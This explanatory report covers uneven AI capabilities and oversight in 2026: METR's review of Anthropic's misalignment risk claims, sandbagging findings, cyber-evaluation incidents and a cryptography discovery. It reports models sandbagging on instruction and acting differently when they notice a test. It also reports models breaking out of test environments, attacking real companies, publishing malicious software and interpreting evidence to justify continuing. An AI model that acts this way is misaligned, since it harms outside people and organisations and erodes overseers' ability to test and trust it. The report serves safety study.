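A system can fail a test of an ability it has, for instance because the testers wrote poor instructions or gave it too little time. METR had a different problem with Mythos 5, which did so well on the 38 tasks that METR couldn't set an upper limit on its abilities. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had also reached their ceiling, and the company had become less confident in its "low" rating for that risk.

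A system might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that some models can do this when told to, subtly enough to be hard to detect. It searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming without being told to. In a few cases, though, models noticed the test and behaved differently. The search relied largely on what the models wrote down, so it is evidence against unprompted sandbagging but can't rule it out.

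#### METR's October review

Anthropic's assessment of its own models relies partly on the models' weaknesses. In its August report, the company argues that they are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. It also lists ways this could be wrong: the models might be better at this than Anthropic believes, the abilities might change suddenly with scale, and the models might recognise tests more often than anyone realises.

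In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

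The reason for a low risk rating matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires a model to be able to cause it (5% likely), to be disposed to cause it (10%) and to get past the safeguards (20%). If these chances are independent, the risk is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.1%. If the next model is certain to be able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 2%, even with the same disposition and safeguards. A company that relies on its models being unable to cause a catastrophe therefore has to make its case again for every model.

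The review was light and based on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had far more access when it later reviewed the risk from automated AI research. It again agreed that the risk was low, but did not agree that the models were clearly below the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. Each time, the reviewers accepted the conclusion, or something close to it, more readily than the argument for it.

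### Strong skills and poor judgement

An uneven system can also cause unintended damage. Morris and colleagues describe a "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman skill in a narrow domain but too little common sense to use it safely. It might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. But they also argue that a highly uneven system may pose less risk of acting beyond human control, because it depends on people to do what it cannot. They call for research on how these effects compare.

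The two claims are compatible because one is about accidents and misuse and the other is about independent action. In 2026, several tests of cyber ability produced real examples that support both.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A second *X-Risk Weekly* digest from X-Risk Daily (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

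The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems, and the company found a fourth in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

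| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | Insisted that it was in a simulation |
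| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

At first, Anthropic saw these cases mainly as operational failures. In September, after a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models were misaligned. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly.

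Mythos 5 comes closest to the Golem Problem, but a lack of ability doesn't fully explain its behaviour. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Mythos 5 evidently could draw the right conclusion, but usually didn't when that would have ended its task. A capability profile leaves out this kind of propensity, so a buyer who saw good scores for reasoning and situational awareness would have had no warning.

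Repeated runs also made it less reassuring that the internal model had stopped its attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record, it usually continued. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The lower rate suggests improvement, but the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated. Their rate in a real environment could be higher or lower.

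The incidents also weaken the idea that gaps in a system's abilities keep it dependent on people. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work without human guidance. In the three cases that Anthropic described in July, the models mostly needed only basic techniques against poorly protected systems. When Mythos 5 could not get something it needed, it tried another way. The models' limitations also did not lead people to supervise them closely. The earliest incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything.

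There is evidence on the other side too. The models kept to their assigned task, worked alone and did not hide what they had done. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three main incidents. In these cases, the models acted recklessly after someone told them to attack a target, which is quite different from choosing their own targets.

A separate test suggests that such behaviour was not extremely rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of AISI's 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model again ran without the cyber safeguards that public models have. The result doesn't show how often this would happen with ordinary users, but it shows that testing a dangerous ability can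 put people outside the test at risk.

### A sudden advance in cryptography

Sometimes a spike obliges people to act even if no system has caused any harm. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

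The companies had told the US government first, and on 2 December the National Security Agency called for a faster move to the new standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that neither company will publish its methods. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much of the work the models did and how much the researchers did. The division hardly matters to people who use the affected cryptography, because even a model whose gaps required expert guidance at every step would have exposed the same weaknesses.

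Defenders now have to replace the weak cryptography before someone else finds the flaws and uses them. The period of exposure is:

exposure = time needed to switch − time until someone else can exploit the flaws

If a bank needs three years to switch and a hostile group needs eight months, the bank is exposed for 28 months. If the bank can switch in six months, it is not exposed. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their systems over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and to switch critical systems sooner.

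That leaves them just under seven months. AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months dates from 2025 and is too general to predict when others will make the same discovery. But two companies have already made such discoveries separately, which suggests the ability doesn't depend on one developer's special method. According to the joint statement, American companies are not the only ones doing this research.

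Morris and colleagues warned in January that an unexpected spike in AI systems' ability to find software vulnerabilities could endanger power grids or banks before their defences were ready. They proposed tracking which spikes grow fastest so that exposed sectors could prepare. In the cryptography case, profiling publicly available models could not have provided such a warning, because the decisive models were unreleased. The warning depended on two developers testing for the ability and telling a government what they found.
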